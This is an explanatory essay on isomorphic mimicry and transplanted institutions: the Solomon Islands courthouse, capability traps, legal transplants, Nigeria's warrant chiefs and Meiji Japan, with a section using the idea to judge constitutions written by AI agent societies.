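# Isomorphic mimicry and transplanted institutions as an analogy for AI agents that copy human templates

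## What it means for an institution to have form without function

In development economics, isomorphic mimicry means adopting the outward form of successful organisations elsewhere, and gaining legitimacy from the likeness, without doing what they do. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes an example from Solomon Islands, where an international mission provided a state-of-the-art courthouse and jail after a civil conflict, at a cost of millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, and the jail held a handful of inmates. Magistrates seldom visited, officials were paid only when there was money, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

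Pritchett and colleagues do not name the town or cite a source for these figures, though they say they know the country well. The details fit Auki, in Malaita province, which had a new courthouse and prison by May 2010, according to RNZ's *Solomons' RAMSI rejects suggestion new court and prison targetting Malaitans* (2010). The government built the courthouse with the Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI), an Australian-led force of police, soldiers and advisers that arrived in 2003. The Solomon Times reported that at the opening the chief justice unveiled a carving of the national coat of arms and called the building "the face of justice". RAMSI's head, Graeme Wilson, promised that police, suspects and victims would no longer wait months for a hearing, and that Malaitans would no longer have to make the long, costly journey to Honiara, the capital.

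### Institution, form and function

An institution is a set of shared rules and roles that shapes what people do, such as a court, a tax or a market. Its form is what it looks like: its written rules, offices, titles, buildings and ceremonies. Everything the guests at Auki saw that day was form, from the carved coat of arms to the rooms for the public prosecutor and the public solicitor.

Wilson's promise concerned function, the difference an institution makes compared with the same world without it. Pritchett and colleagues draw the line more loosely, between what institutions look like and what they do. The comparison matters because a busy institution may change very little. A court that hears many cases has hardly any function if village chiefs would have settled the same disputes as fairly and as fast, while one that seldom sits may have a large function if the prospect of a hearing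 makes people settle beforehand. Two uses in a year are therefore strong but not conclusive evidence against the Auki courthouse. So is the backlog, which might have grown faster without the building. The strongest evidence is that magistrates came so rarely, because people who don't expect a hearing feel no pressure from it to settle.

People who run aid programmes make a similar distinction between outputs and results. Cox, Duituturaga and Scheye (2012), in *Solomon Islands Case Study*, evaluated RAMSI's law and justice programme for the Australian government. Its outputs included finished buildings, trained staff, job descriptions for 473 government employees, and magistrates' courts that sat 25 per cent more often in 2010 than in 2009. Cox and colleagues counted these as achievements but said they did not show that citizens were getting better justice. They judged that at best three to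 five of the 33 police indicators measured the daily delivery of safety. The police collected crime figures broken down by age and gender, but a 2010 study found nobody in the force who used them. The time that prisoners spent awaiting trial rose by more than 40 per cent in a year, perhaps partly because three judges had been suspended.

The courthouse sat idle largely because of transport costs and low demand. Courts could offer only minimal services beyond Honiara unless RAMSI paid for the transport, and Cox and colleagues heard that magistrates on the island of Isabel had worked for a total of five days in 2010. In a national survey that year, 44 per cent of those with a dispute named a chief or "big man" as their main source of help, and 27 per cent named the police. Fewer than one in ten respondents mentioned courts or other modern bodies when asked how to improve the settling of disputes,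 though few people answered these questions, a limitation noted in the survey report.

The people, habits, incentives and other institutions that an institution needs to work are its supporting conditions. Here they include magistrates, transport, salaries and the habit of taking quarrels to court. Cox and colleagues thought the Auki buildings could be a worthwhile investment if donors stayed for the long term, but poor value if donors cut back sharply, because the government would struggle to maintain them. The same building could therefore have a function or lack it, depending on its supporting conditions.

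It could also gain a function later, so "form without function" describes an institution only at a particular time. In October 2024 the Auki magistrates' court travelled to Malu'u, in the north of Malaita, and took up seven cases in five days, according to the Royal Solomon Islands Police Force's *Three convicts, four on trial for the next court circuit hearing* (2024). This shows that the court was active, but not how the same cases would have ended otherwise.

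A given function also doesn't require a particular form. Pritchett and colleagues point to Dutch schools, whose pupils score at or slightly above the average for rich countries. The government mostly funds pupils to attend schools of their own choosing, run by a variety of organisations, though from a distance the system looks like a conventional state bureaucracy. Across the colonial world, institutions with identical organisation charts produced very different results. An observer who looks only at form will therefore overlook some institutions that work and credit others that don't.

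### Where the term comes from

In biology, mimicry is a resemblance that benefits the mimic. Harmless hoverflies have yellow and black stripes like those of wasps, so birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave the hoverflies alone too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who described it in Amazonian butterflies in 1862. Lant Pritchett and Frauke de Weijer adopted the biological sense in *Fragile States* (2010), using the example of an animal that looks more dangerous than it is.

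"Isomorphic" means "of the same shape", and the term came to development economics through sociology. Philipp Krause, then at the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, traced this history in *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013). In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell used isomorphism to explain why so many modern organisations look alike. They argued that organisations copy one another, often with no evidence that copying improves their work; the theory of legitimacy addresses why they do so anyway. Krause noted that the term had become more negative over time. Mimicry helps the butterfly, and for DiMaggio and Powell it may or may not help an organisation's performance, but Pritchett and colleagues treat it as a reason why poor states fail to improve. Krause thought this too harsh on copying in general.

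A hoverfly has no sting, but its stripes help it survive. An organisation that mimics may likewise gain a budget, a loan or a good reputation. "Without function" therefore has to mean without the function that the form implies, and one must name that function before declaring it absent. Even the Auki courthouse had some effect in its first years, because its construction gave work to more than 250 Malaitans, but providing that work is not the function of a court.

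*Looking Like a State* also gives the example of a school programme in India. In 1996 researchers surveyed rural schools in several states and found 48 per cent of teachers absent. From 2001 the central government paid for buildings, new teachers, training and larger budgets, and enrolment went up. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent. The programme may have served the function of bringing children into school, but on this evidence it did not reduce teacher absence, unless absence would otherwise have risen.

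Terence Wood, then a doctoral student in Canberra, objected to the whole idea in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011). Wood accepted that it is far easier to create something that looks like a health ministry than to get clinics running, but noted that health and education had improved in most of the poorest countries while their governance scores barely moved. Wood suggested that imitation may therefore help a state to govern well enough, if not well. The objection doesn't refute the concept, but it does mean that "form without function" will often be a matter of degree, and that a verdict may change with the outcome measured.

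### Three ways to borrow an institution

Copies fail for different reasons. An organisation may copy a form to gain legitimacy, because funders or superiors reward it. Krause's example is a government that writes a poverty-reduction strategy to its donors' specification because debt relief and cheaper loans depend on it. A transplant, which is a law or institution moved from the place where it developed, may fail because the new place lacks the conditions that supported it, even if the people who moved it were sincere. Or people may copy the visible actions of a successful group without knowing which of those actions brought the success. Krause suspects that such ignorance is normal, since reformers rarely have good evidence of why an institution works, and that copying can still succeed if the copier keeps adapting. After 1868, Japan copied its postal system from Britain, its police from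 France and its army from Prussia, and benefited from doing so.

The reasons can combine. At Auki the buildings gave donors something attractive and measurable to show for their money, but the magistrates did not come. Distinguishing the reasons is still useful because the remedies differ. More magistrates would help a transplanted court, but they would not fix the problem where a government only ever wanted the loan.

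### Agents that write constitutions

The gap between form and function has recently become a question about software too. A language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and keeps a memory. The program runs in a loop. It gives the model a text describing its goal, its current situation and notes on what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as sending a message, paying another agent or editing a file. The program carries out the action, adds the outcome to the text and gives it back to the model. The model itself normally retains nothing between calls, so the agent can't take yesterday's vote into account unless the program includes it in the text.

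An agent society consists of many agents that interact over time in a shared setting, such as a simulated town with food and money or a message board. The agents may all run on one model with different instructions, or on several models from different companies. Such societies, including those on Moltbook (a social network for agents) and in Emergence World (a simulated world), have produced constitutions, courts, taxes and religions within days.

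The text of a constitution written by AI agents is poor evidence that the constitution has any effect, because agents can write one so easily. The builders of the Auki courthouse spent nearly eight million Solomon Islands dollars within the country alone, and spending that much at least suggests that somebody wanted a court, or wanted to be seen to want one. An agent, by contrast, can draft a preamble, a bill of rights and a supreme court in a minute or so, drawing on the constitutions of many countries somewhere in its training data.

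What the agents do next is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Suppose that thirty agents in a simulated town adopt a constitution with a court and a ten per cent tax to fill a common granary. Afterwards they quote its articles, address one agent as Chief Justice, and pay the tax. The quotations and the title are form. The payments look like function but may not be, because the constitution may not have caused them. Developers train models to be cooperative, so the agents might have filled the granary without a constitution. Or the town's software might deduct a tenth of every harvest whatever the articles say.

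If the simulated town had a fuller granary or settled disputes faster with the constitution than without it, that would be evidence that the constitution serves a function. A researcher can test this by restarting the town from the same first day without the constitution and repeating both versions often enough to tell its effect from chance. The same test is impossible for the courthouse in Malaita, because nobody can rerun 2010 without it.

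## How organisations gain legitimacy by copying form

Many organisations that fail at their jobs last for decades, even though they would seem likely to lose their funding. The American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Older theories, going back to Max Weber, held that modern organisations have departments, rulebooks and job titles because these are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. But Meyer and Rowan pointed out that researchers who looked inside organisations often found that staff broke the rules, managers did not carry out their decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. The spread of formal structure therefore needed some explanation besides efficiency.

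### Structure as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations copy form to gain legitimacy. Laws, professions and public opinion establish that a proper hospital has an obstetrics department and that a proper company has safety rules. Meyer and Rowan called such beliefs myths, though a myth in this sense can be true. As Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, these beliefs begin as solutions to problems that many organisations face. They become myths when people expect every organisation to conform to them, whether or not anyone has checked that conforming helps.

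Conforming brings money and protection. A firm may commission economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes, and still benefit because investors take its plans more seriously. If the plans fail, managers can cite the forecasts as proof that they acted prudently. A building owner who puts up No Smoking signs avoids a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the rule.

The same rules can get in the way of the work. A compulsory curriculum may not suit the children in a particular class, and a bus company has to serve its required routes even when few people ride them. Outsiders' demands may also conflict. An organisation that refuses these demands risks losing support, and one that openly admits its structure doesn't fit its work discredits itself.

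Meyer and Rowan thought organisations escape this bind through decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's official structure and what it does. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't look closely at it. They keep goals vague and count what is easy to count, so a hospital reports patients treated rather than patients cured. Staff solve practical problems among themselves, often against the rules. All this depends on what Meyer and Rowan called a logic of confidence, in which everyone assumes everyone else is doing their job. An inspection would imply distrust and might expose the gap, so managers keep inspections rare or ceremonial, and trustees, accreditors and government agencies tend to accept credentials at face value.

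A decoupled organisation may still work well. A hospital that ignores its cure rates may cure most of its patients, and Meyer and Rowan thought that shared confidence could encourage staff to make things work behind the scenes. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations are effective overall. Decoupling alone therefore does not show that an organisation fails at its work, only that its official structure is not what produces the results.

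They expected ceremony to matter most where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. Buyers and governments can inspect each car a factory makes, but they can't easily inspect what a school has done for a graduate. The article supports these claims with illustrations and other people's research, and has no data of its own. It suggests tests, such as whether banks lend more to firms whose plans come with econometric projections.

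### Three pressures to look alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell described how people who rationally try to change their organisations make them more and more alike. They attributed this paradox to coercive, mimetic and normative pressures.

Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on for money or permission. In Meyer and Rowan's account, American private schools had to match the official categories of teachers, pupils and subjects so closely that they gained little from being different.

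Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads people to copy whoever seems successful. When Swedish officials reformed their budget process in the 1990s, they consulted a new index of European budget institutions by the economist Jürgen von Hagen. According to Krause, they did not want to stay in the "spaghetti league" with Italy.

Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training tend to recommend the same structures wherever they work. After psychologists developed a theory of how to select staff and colleges began to certify specialists in it, personnel departments appeared in organisations of every kind.

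A finance ministry in a poor country may face all these pressures at once, from a lender's conditions, from its own uncertainty and from consultants with similar degrees. Countries can therefore end up with strikingly similar reforms. Matt Andrews, an economist at Harvard, surveyed budget reforms by 31 African governments and found that most were pursuing multi-year spending plans, performance budgeting and top-down budgeting, often at the same time. Krause considered it inconceivable that a sound analysis of each country's needs had produced such similar programmes, since rich countries differ widely in how they budget. The survey is good evidence that something other than local need shaped the reforms, but the similarity alone can't show which pressure caused it or whether the reforms failed.

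The literature may also overstate how alike organisations become. Beckert (2010) observed that sociologists in this tradition have concentrated on how institutions converge and neglected how they diverge.

### Why copying can be the best strategy

Pritchett and colleagues extended these ideas from organisations to states and added an account of incentives at three levels. Front-line workers and their leaders decide how much effort to make. The organisations they work in, such as ministries, firms and charities, need legitimacy to survive. A wider system of politicians, funders and administrative rules determines how an organisation can earn that legitimacy.

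An organisation can gain legitimacy by demonstrating results or by resembling something that experts have approved elsewhere. Which route is more effective depends on whether the system leaves room for new methods, and on whether those in charge judge a new method by whether it works or by whether it fits the current agenda.

These conditions affect everyone in an organisation, including frontline staff such as teachers and nurses. If superiors reward results, a head of department has reason to protect a nurse who departs from the manual to help a patient. But if they reward resemblance to successful organisations, the nurse takes a risk by departing from the manual and loses nothing by following it, even when that doesn't help the patient. Pritchett and colleagues therefore attribute poor performance more to the incentives and expectations around individuals than to their character or talent.

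A simple calculation shows why a sensible minister might copy. Suppose a ministry receives a reward R for adopting an approved reform, whether or not it works. An untried local method would bring 2R, but only if it works and superiors notice. It has a 0.8 probability of working, and superiors notice a success with probability q. The expected reward from the local method is therefore 2R × 0.8 × q, or 1.6qR, which exceeds R only if q is greater than 0.625. When q is lower than that, the ministry does better by copying, even though the local method would probably have served the public well.

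Markets can reward novelty that experts dismiss. In the 1980s, engineers at the best computer firms regarded the personal computer as a toy for hobbyists, and by their standards it was inferior to a mainframe. It spread because customers could buy it anyway. Citizens usually can't switch to another ministry. Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wants rival police forces, but they leave open how a public monopoly could recognise and reward a better method.

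India's national school programme fits this account well, since teacher absence was 48 per cent both before and after it. Many people considered the programme a major success because enrolment and other numerical indicators had risen, but ASER, a nationwide survey of children's learning, found no systematic improvement in basic reading and arithmetic. Officials could meet targets for buildings, hiring and training without any teacher spending more time in class. But these figures don't show officials' motives, because they would be the same if officials had sincerely expected better buildings and more training to reduce teacher absence.

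### Too much too soon

When an organisation looks capable, people are also tempted to give it more work than it can do. In *Capability Traps?* (2010), Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews call this premature load bearing, in which unrealistic expectations about how far and how fast an administration will improve create demands that weaken or even destroy its capability.

Suppose a government sets up a tax authority on a foreign model and gives it a tax code with dozens of exemptions. Inspectors who cannot check the claims must guess or make private deals with taxpayers. Once such deals become normal, the authority may collect even a simple tax less well than a smaller office with a simpler code would have. The demands of the code have then damaged an ability the authority had at the start, which mimicry alone does not necessarily do.

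Budget reform after wars is an example of such overloading. In a study of eight post-conflict countries by the Overseas Development Institute and the World Bank, seven tried to introduce spending plans covering several years, and only one could count as a success. Krause, who took part in the study, notes that many budget officials were still struggling to make the plan for a single year credible, and that the reforms tied up scarce resources. It is less clear whether the annual budgets became worse as a result.

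*Confronting capability traps* (Curtain 2011) describes how foreign advisers contribute to the problem by recommending mechanisms that can't work in the country concerned and insisting on introducing them quickly. A reader working on an advisory project for the Indonesian government replied with rough figures to illustrate the mismatch. Australia's government spent about 15,000 dollars a year per inhabitant, and Indonesia's spent about 500.

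When a programme fails, the obvious responses can prolong the failure. Pritchett and colleagues discuss four of them:

- A government can adopt a better policy, but if the new policy is just as hard to carry out, it will fail too, some years later.
- It can train its staff. Training helps little if the organisation is trying to do too much, and may also misjudge the people. Another of Curtain's readers interviewed 63 staff in three directorates in Timor-Leste, whose civil servants donors tended to regard as beginners. Nearly half had done similar jobs under the Indonesian administration, for more than six years on average.
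- Donors can protect their own project with a separate office and better-paid staff. The project may succeed, but often at a cost that the government could never afford across the country.
- They can spend more on the same design, on the grounds that it works in Denmark.

All of these are reasonable in some circumstances, so an official can recommend any of them in good faith. But each also lets the government and its donors report activity for several more years before anyone has to ask whether the organisation has improved.

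### Three hundred years to reach Singapore

Pritchett and colleagues call the result a capability trap, in which an organisation or government keeps reforming on paper but hardly gets better at its job. To show how slow progress has been, they estimated how long various countries would take to reach Singapore's administrative capability.

Their worked example is Myanmar. They took a World Bank index of government effectiveness for 2008 and rescaled it so that Somalia, the lowest, scored 1 and Singapore scored 10. Myanmar scored 2.5. If it started from 1 at independence in 1948, it gained 1.5 points in 60 years, or 0.025 points a year. At that rate, it would take another 300 years to close the remaining 7.5-point gap with Singapore.

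For any country with a score s, n years after independence, the same method gives:

years needed = n × (10 − s) / (s − 1)

The starting point of 1 is meant to favour Myanmar. If the country already had some capability in 1948, its average progress since then was slower than the estimate assumes, and the wait would be longer. The estimate is therefore a minimum, provided that the administration of 1948 was no weaker than Somalia's in 2008 and that progress continues at its past average.

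The number is sensitive to small changes in the country's score, because the formula divides by the small distance between that score and the bottom of the scale. A score of 3 instead of 2.5 would have cut Myanmar's wait to 210 years, and a score of 2 would have raised it to 480. Other indices give 500 and 750 years. For Haiti, the estimates range from 583 to 4,080 years. The average of 672 years for the fifteen weakest countries therefore depends heavily on a few very low scores and on experts' subjective ratings.

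Pritchett and colleagues also used ratings that track countries from 1985 to 2009. At its past pace, Myanmar would take 72 years to reach Singapore's bureaucratic quality, but its score for controlling corruption had not improved, so it would never reach Singapore's level on that measure. Most of the 30 lowest-ranked countries had become worse on both measures, partly because a list of today's weakest countries will include many that have recently declined. The median change across all the countries rated was zero, which is more telling because that figure doesn't depend on selecting the weakest countries.

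The arithmetic is a useful check on plans. A donor that expects a ministry to reach a high standard within a five-year project is assuming a pace far beyond anything in that country's record. The arithmetic is of little use as a forecast, because countries don't develop at a steady pace, and a new government or a war can change that pace within a decade. It also doesn't show why a state is weak. Conflict, poverty and predatory rulers could all keep a state weak without any mimicry, so evidence about particular reforms is needed to show that mimicry is a cause.

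### Copying as a stage towards function

The main objection is that successful states copied too. Krause argues that reforms that solve a real local problem nearly always involve some imitation. In the late 1990s, Chile's government added foreign ideas about performance management to a budget process that already worked well, and Mexico then drew on Chile's experience. In Japan, the best-known case, officials planned many changes to the foreign models they had chosen (Westney, *The Emulation of Western Organizational Patterns in Meiji Japan*, 1989). On this view, people start with a copied form and revise it until it works.

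Krause also defends some copying that never produces working institutions. A government that adopts a donor's preferred procedures to get cheaper loans may be making a good bargain, since the alternative is to raise taxes. It misleads the donor but acts competently in its own interest. He is alarmed instead by what he calls institutional ventriloquism, in which foreign advisers plan, write and carry out reforms for a government too fragmented to act as a whole. Each ministry then follows its own funders, and the state never learns to adapt anything for itself.

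These examples show that institutions can copy and still succeed, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Krause chose them because they turned out well, and Sweden and Chile had capable administrations before they borrowed anything. If copying were normally a step towards working institutions, the ratings of weak states should have risen after decades of borrowing. But the median change between 1985 and 2009 was zero, though the ratings are coarse and could miss gradual improvement.

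The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Krause wants donors to stop paying for copied reforms, and Pritchett has compared institutions to tennis strokes, which look much alike among good players because of how the body works but take long practice to acquire. They differ on whether a weak state that begins by copying will go on to practise what it copied. Krause's own distinction suggests that this depends on whether the government can act and learn as a whole, and the states that receive the most advice often can't.

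### Exceptions and remedies

Pritchett and colleagues accept that some solutions work in many countries. Everyone should have access to effective low-cost vaccines, and there are only so many tools for stopping hyperinflation. A cheap way to desalinate water would also work anywhere. They doubt this holds for work that requires enormous numbers of face-to-face decisions, such as teaching, policing and judging. A single programme can involve both kinds of work. A vaccine has the same effect in any country, but a vaccination campaign depends on nurses turning up for work.

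In 2012 they favoured Cash on Delivery, in which a donor and a government agree on a target, the government pursues it however it likes, and the donor pays once an independent party has confirmed the result. This would reward function directly. On Devpolicy, Terence Wood predicted that it would fail because leaders in the worst-governed countries lack the power to improve services even when they have a reason to. He expected the neediest countries to end up with the least aid as a result. The arrangement could also be gamed, because a measure of results is still an indicator, and Krause points out that insincere mimicry flourishes wherever strong rewards depend on an indicator.

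Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock set out a fuller remedy in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation* (2013). Their method, PDIA, begins with a problem that local people have chosen instead of a solution from abroad. Those in authority allow a team to depart from standard practice. The team tries something small, looks at the result within weeks and adjusts, while involving enough people for a successful change to last and spread. A team using PDIA on the backlog of 800 cases in Solomon Islands would begin by asking why those cases were waiting. If magistrates could not afford to travel, the team might pay for two months of journeys, count the hearings and then decide what to try next, perhaps without ever proposing a courthouse.

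The evidence that PDIA works is still limited. Much of it comes from case studies, often by people who helped to run the programmes. A case study can show that a team solved its problem, but seldom that the same officials would have done worse with conventional support. PDIA's design makes comparison difficult because each team chooses its own problem and changes its plan along the way, leaving no common outcome to measure across countries. Evaluators could still record and measure each team's problem at the start, then track similar offices that had asked to join but had to wait, for comparison.

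## Why imported laws and colonial institutions often fail to work

In the early twentieth century China introduced the limited liability company, a Western legal form that lets strangers invest in a business without risking more than they put in. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, report that many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses. The owners had little reason to incorporate, since relatives supplied most of the money and kinship ties ensured that people paid what they owed.

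Imported law can fail like this even when everyone involved is sincere, because a law's wording is easier to copy than the conditions that support it. Berkowitz and colleagues illustrate this with the rule against stealing, whose wording doesn't settle whether it covers overgrazing a common pasture or taking something with the intention of returning it. In the country where a rule developed, judges and citizens largely share unwritten answers to such questions. Without those shared answers, judges in a country that imports the rule may apply it in ways that seem arbitrary, or not apply it at all. People then take their disputes elsewhere, so the judges gain little experience and the government has little reason to pay for better courts.

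An institution therefore needs people who understand it and people who want what it offers, as well as staff and money. It also depends on other institutions, as company law depends on audits, registers and bailiffs. Powerful people must be willing to accept its decisions. Even then, it may go unused if an older arrangement already serves the same purpose, as the Chinese kinship networks did in the case of company law.

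### The dispute over legal transplants

Comparative lawyers disagree about how often borrowed law fails and, to some extent, about what counts as failure. In *Legal Transplants* (1974), the legal historian Alan Watson argued that societies take most of their law from other societies, so most law operates somewhere very different from where it began. A later chapter, also called *Legal Transplants*, argues that lawmakers borrow because it saves them from thinking, even if the result doesn't suit the society or its rulers. Lawyers also need an authority to cite, and a respected foreign code provides one. Watson's history is strong evidence that societies borrow rules, but much weaker evidence of how those rules worked afterwards. He did not expect a borrowed rule to operate exactly as it had in its original society.

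*On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, by the labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund (1974), asks which foreign laws a reformer can safely use. It places laws on a scale between a carburettor, which works in any suitable car, and a kidney, which a new body may reject. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu had argued that one nation's laws would suit another only by great chance, because laws depend on climate, religion, trade and customs as well as on government. Kahn-Freund thought that industrial life had reduced many of these differences while political differences had grown. He therefore expected rules that allocate power to be the hardest to transfer.

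Family law transferred surprisingly well, though one might expect it to be the law closest to a nation's customs. England's 1969 divorce reform copied even details from Australia and New Zealand. The English jury was less successful abroad. Liberals introduced it in France and Germany in the nineteenth century, but it upset the division of power between judges and advocates, and the legal profession hated it. Both countries later replaced it with mixed panels of judges and lay people, and few people seem to have objected. Some political institutions did transfer, however. Many continental countries copied France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État.

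Kahn-Freund also predicted that Britain would reject two parts of its Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which borrowed heavily from American labour law. The first was the American idea that agreements between unions and employers are contracts. American agreements were formal documents, generally for a single plant, which a court could interpret. British ones were steps in continuous bargaining and rested on often unwritten custom. The second part let a court make decisions, such as which union an employer must recognise, that Kahn-Freund thought ministers should answer for in Parliament. Most unions refused to register under the Act, and Parliament repealed it in 1974 after a change of government. That supports his prediction, although the unions might have fought a home-grown law with the same aims just as hard.

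Pierre Legrand took a more radical position in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997), accepting that ideas and wording migrate but denying that they ever remain unchanged in their new setting. Legrand argued that a rule's meaning is part of the rule, and that it "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another". No transplant could succeed by so strict a standard. The standard also does little to distinguish useful imports from useless ones, since a rule may acquire a new meaning and still settle disputes well.

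Teubner (1998) argued in *Legal Irritants* that a foreign rule irritates the legal system it enters, and that both the rule and its surroundings change. He therefore thought it a mistake to ask whether the system accepts or rejects the rule. His example was good faith, a principle of continental contract law that a European directive brought into British consumer law in the 1990s. English judges had earlier dismissed a duty to negotiate in good faith as "unworkable in practice", while German judges and professors had built an elaborate system of abstract duties on the principle. Teubner predicted that British judges would instead develop it case by case, from relationships such as landlord and tenant, so that a measure intended to unify European law would create new differences. A 2013 High Court ruling fits this prediction. The judge found a duty of good faith in one distribution contract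 because of the relationship between the parties, but declined to find one in all commercial contracts.

Teubner also thought that Kahn-Freund had overrated politics. A law may depend just as closely on how firms raise money or how hospitals work, in which case it will have little effect unless those change too. Teubner's account is more useful than a simple choice between success and failure, but it is harder to refute because almost any outcome could count as irritation.

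### A study of 49 countries

Berkowitz and colleagues tried to measure how much the way a country borrows its laws matters. They used 49 non-socialist countries from earlier research, which had suggested that the choice of legal family was decisive and that English common law protected investors best. They classed ten as origins because their modern legal systems had developed largely at home. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century.

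A transplant counted as receptive if the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. An informed choice between foreign models could count as adaptation even if the text hardly changed. Eleven countries counted as receptive, including Japan, Chile, Belgium and Australia. The other 28, including Nigeria, India and Colombia, were unreceptive. Colombia had copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly.

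The outcome was an index of "legality", the effectiveness of legal institutions. It combined ratings from 1980 to 1995 for the efficiency of courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. The statistical model, with rounded figures, was:

legality = 16.7 − 3.0 × unreceptive − 2.1 × French law + 4.3 × OECD member

Each term on the right is 1 if the description fits the country and 0 if it doesn't. A country with English law outside the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) would therefore score 16.7 if its transplant was receptive and 13.7 if it was not. The gap is 70 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries' scores were spread. Receptive transplants did about as well as origin countries.

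In a further equation, each extra point of legality was associated with a rise of 0.329 in the natural logarithm of income per head. The unrounded gap of 3.017 points therefore corresponds to an income about 2.7 times as high. Colombia's income per head was 1,400 dollars in 1994, and the model implies it would have been about 3,785 dollars if the country had adapted its law. Once the model included legality, the manner of borrowing had no separate association with income.

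The laws hardly differed between the two groups. On an index of shareholder protection, receptive countries averaged 3.3 and unreceptive ones 2.9. For creditor protection, the averages were 1.9 and 2.6, slightly favoring the unreceptive countries. Neither difference was statistically significant. Countries with laws of similar quality on paper thus differed greatly in practice, as one would expect if a country can copy the form of a law without its function.

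The gap in legality persisted when Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified the most doubtful countries, and it was somewhat larger in another set of ratings, from 1997 and 1998. Whether the manner of borrowing caused the gap is much less certain. In Australia, Canada and New Zealand, people were familiar with English law because British settlers had brought it and taken power from the existing inhabitants. The settlers also brought capital, schooling and trade connections, any of which could have led to better courts. Rich countries can also afford better courts, so higher income may raise legality as well as result from it. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21, so it is hard to separate the effect of borrowing from whatever else distinguishes rich countries.

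The researchers had to use judgement to classify the countries, and they did so long after the results were known. They also based each country's type on a single period. The legal theorist William Twining questions the common assumption behind this, that a country adopts foreign law at one moment and the law then stays much the same. Singapore and Hong Kong were classed as unreceptive, yet both were rich and had well-regarded courts by the 1990s, so even if a poor start does harm, a country can evidently recover from it.

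### Warrant chiefs in southeastern Nigeria

Britain governed much of colonial Africa by indirect rule, in which British officers supervised local rulers who collected taxes and judged cases. In northern Nigeria, Muslim emirs already had courts, officials and tax collectors. But the peoples of the southeast, including the Igbo, lived in autonomous communities and did not believe in a single ruler, according to Zikoko's *How Lugard Introduced Indirect Rule to Colonial Nigeria*. In most Igbo villages, elders, title holders and groups of men of the same age decided common matters in open meetings, and women held their own meetings.

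British officers appointed chiefs anyway. From the 1890s they gave selected men a warrant to sit as judges in a "native court". These warrant chiefs also recruited labour for roads and passed on the government's orders. Some already had standing in their communities. Others had come forward to meet the British, and some villages put up men of no importance in case the British meant to seize whoever came. After 1914 the governor-general, Frederick Lugard, brought the southeast closer to the northern model. He withdrew British officers from the routine work of the courts, which left the chiefs and their clerks freer to take bribes.

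Many British officers sincerely believed that every African society must have chiefs, and they had no lender to impress. But a warrant changed who could hold a leader to account. An elder who abused his position could lose his influence in the village meeting, whereas a warrant chief owed his position to the district officer, and only the government could remove him. The British system also had no place for "sitting on a man", the Igbo women's own sanction. The University of Kent's *The 'Women's War', 1929* describes how they shamed an offender with dancing, songs, noise and lewd gestures.

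In 1928 the government gave the chiefs a heavier task when it began to collect a direct tax from men in the southeast, a case of what Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. In November 1929 the warrant chief at Oloko, acting on British instructions, sent a teacher named Emeruwa to count people and livestock. Officials had counted the men before taxing them, so the women concluded that they would be taxed next. Many of them lived by selling palm oil, and its price had fallen.

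The women marched on Emeruwa's compound and then on the chief's, singing, dancing and carrying palm fronds. History Today's *The Women's War Breaks Out* recounts that the district officer imprisoned both men to placate the protesters, but this encouraged them. The protests spread across two provinces, where women attacked the native courts and chiefs' houses, and crowds looted European trading posts. By the time troops restored order in December, the women had destroyed ten native courts and damaged others, according to *Warrant Chiefs, Africa*. The troops opened fire eight times and killed about 55 women.

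The revolt alone does not prove that the chiefs caused it, because a new tax during a slump might have provoked a revolt under any rulers. *Peasants, Depression, and Rural Revolts* quotes a witness who told the official inquiry that women did not want to pay tax and said, "we want the tax on men to be abolished". The Ghanaian historian Adu Boahen, whom Trask quotes in *Riot or Rebellion?* (2004), blamed the tax, the new courts and the warrant chiefs together. The women's choice of targets is better evidence against the institution, because they pulled down courts when they could have attacked only the tax collectors.

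The system supplied the government with labour for some three decades and delivered the tax of 1928, but it did not provide what the word "chief" implies, leadership that a community recognises as its own. Lord Hailey, a former colonial governor in India, wrote in 1943 that the value of native authorities depended largely on how carefully officials had first established where authority really lay. The passage is reprinted in the American Historical Association's *England's Indirect Rule in Its African Colonies*.

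In 1930 the government abolished the warrant chiefs and appointed women to the native courts, as British Online Archives' *The Women's War in Colonial Nigeria, 1929* records. The Gale Review's *'Sporadic riots' and 'false reports'* points out that the report of the government's inquiry recommended paying more attention to women's political influence but also forbidding mass meetings, even though women exercised much of their influence through them.

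### Meiji Japan's post, police and navy

Japan's Meiji government, which took power in 1868, borrowed institutions from abroad partly to gain legitimacy. Treaties allowed Westerners in Japan to be tried by their own consuls, and Western governments would not give up that privilege until Japan had laws they recognised. But Japan also needed institutions that could deliver mail, keep order and defend the coast. In 1871 several of the government's most powerful members left on a tour of the United States and Europe that lasted nearly two years.

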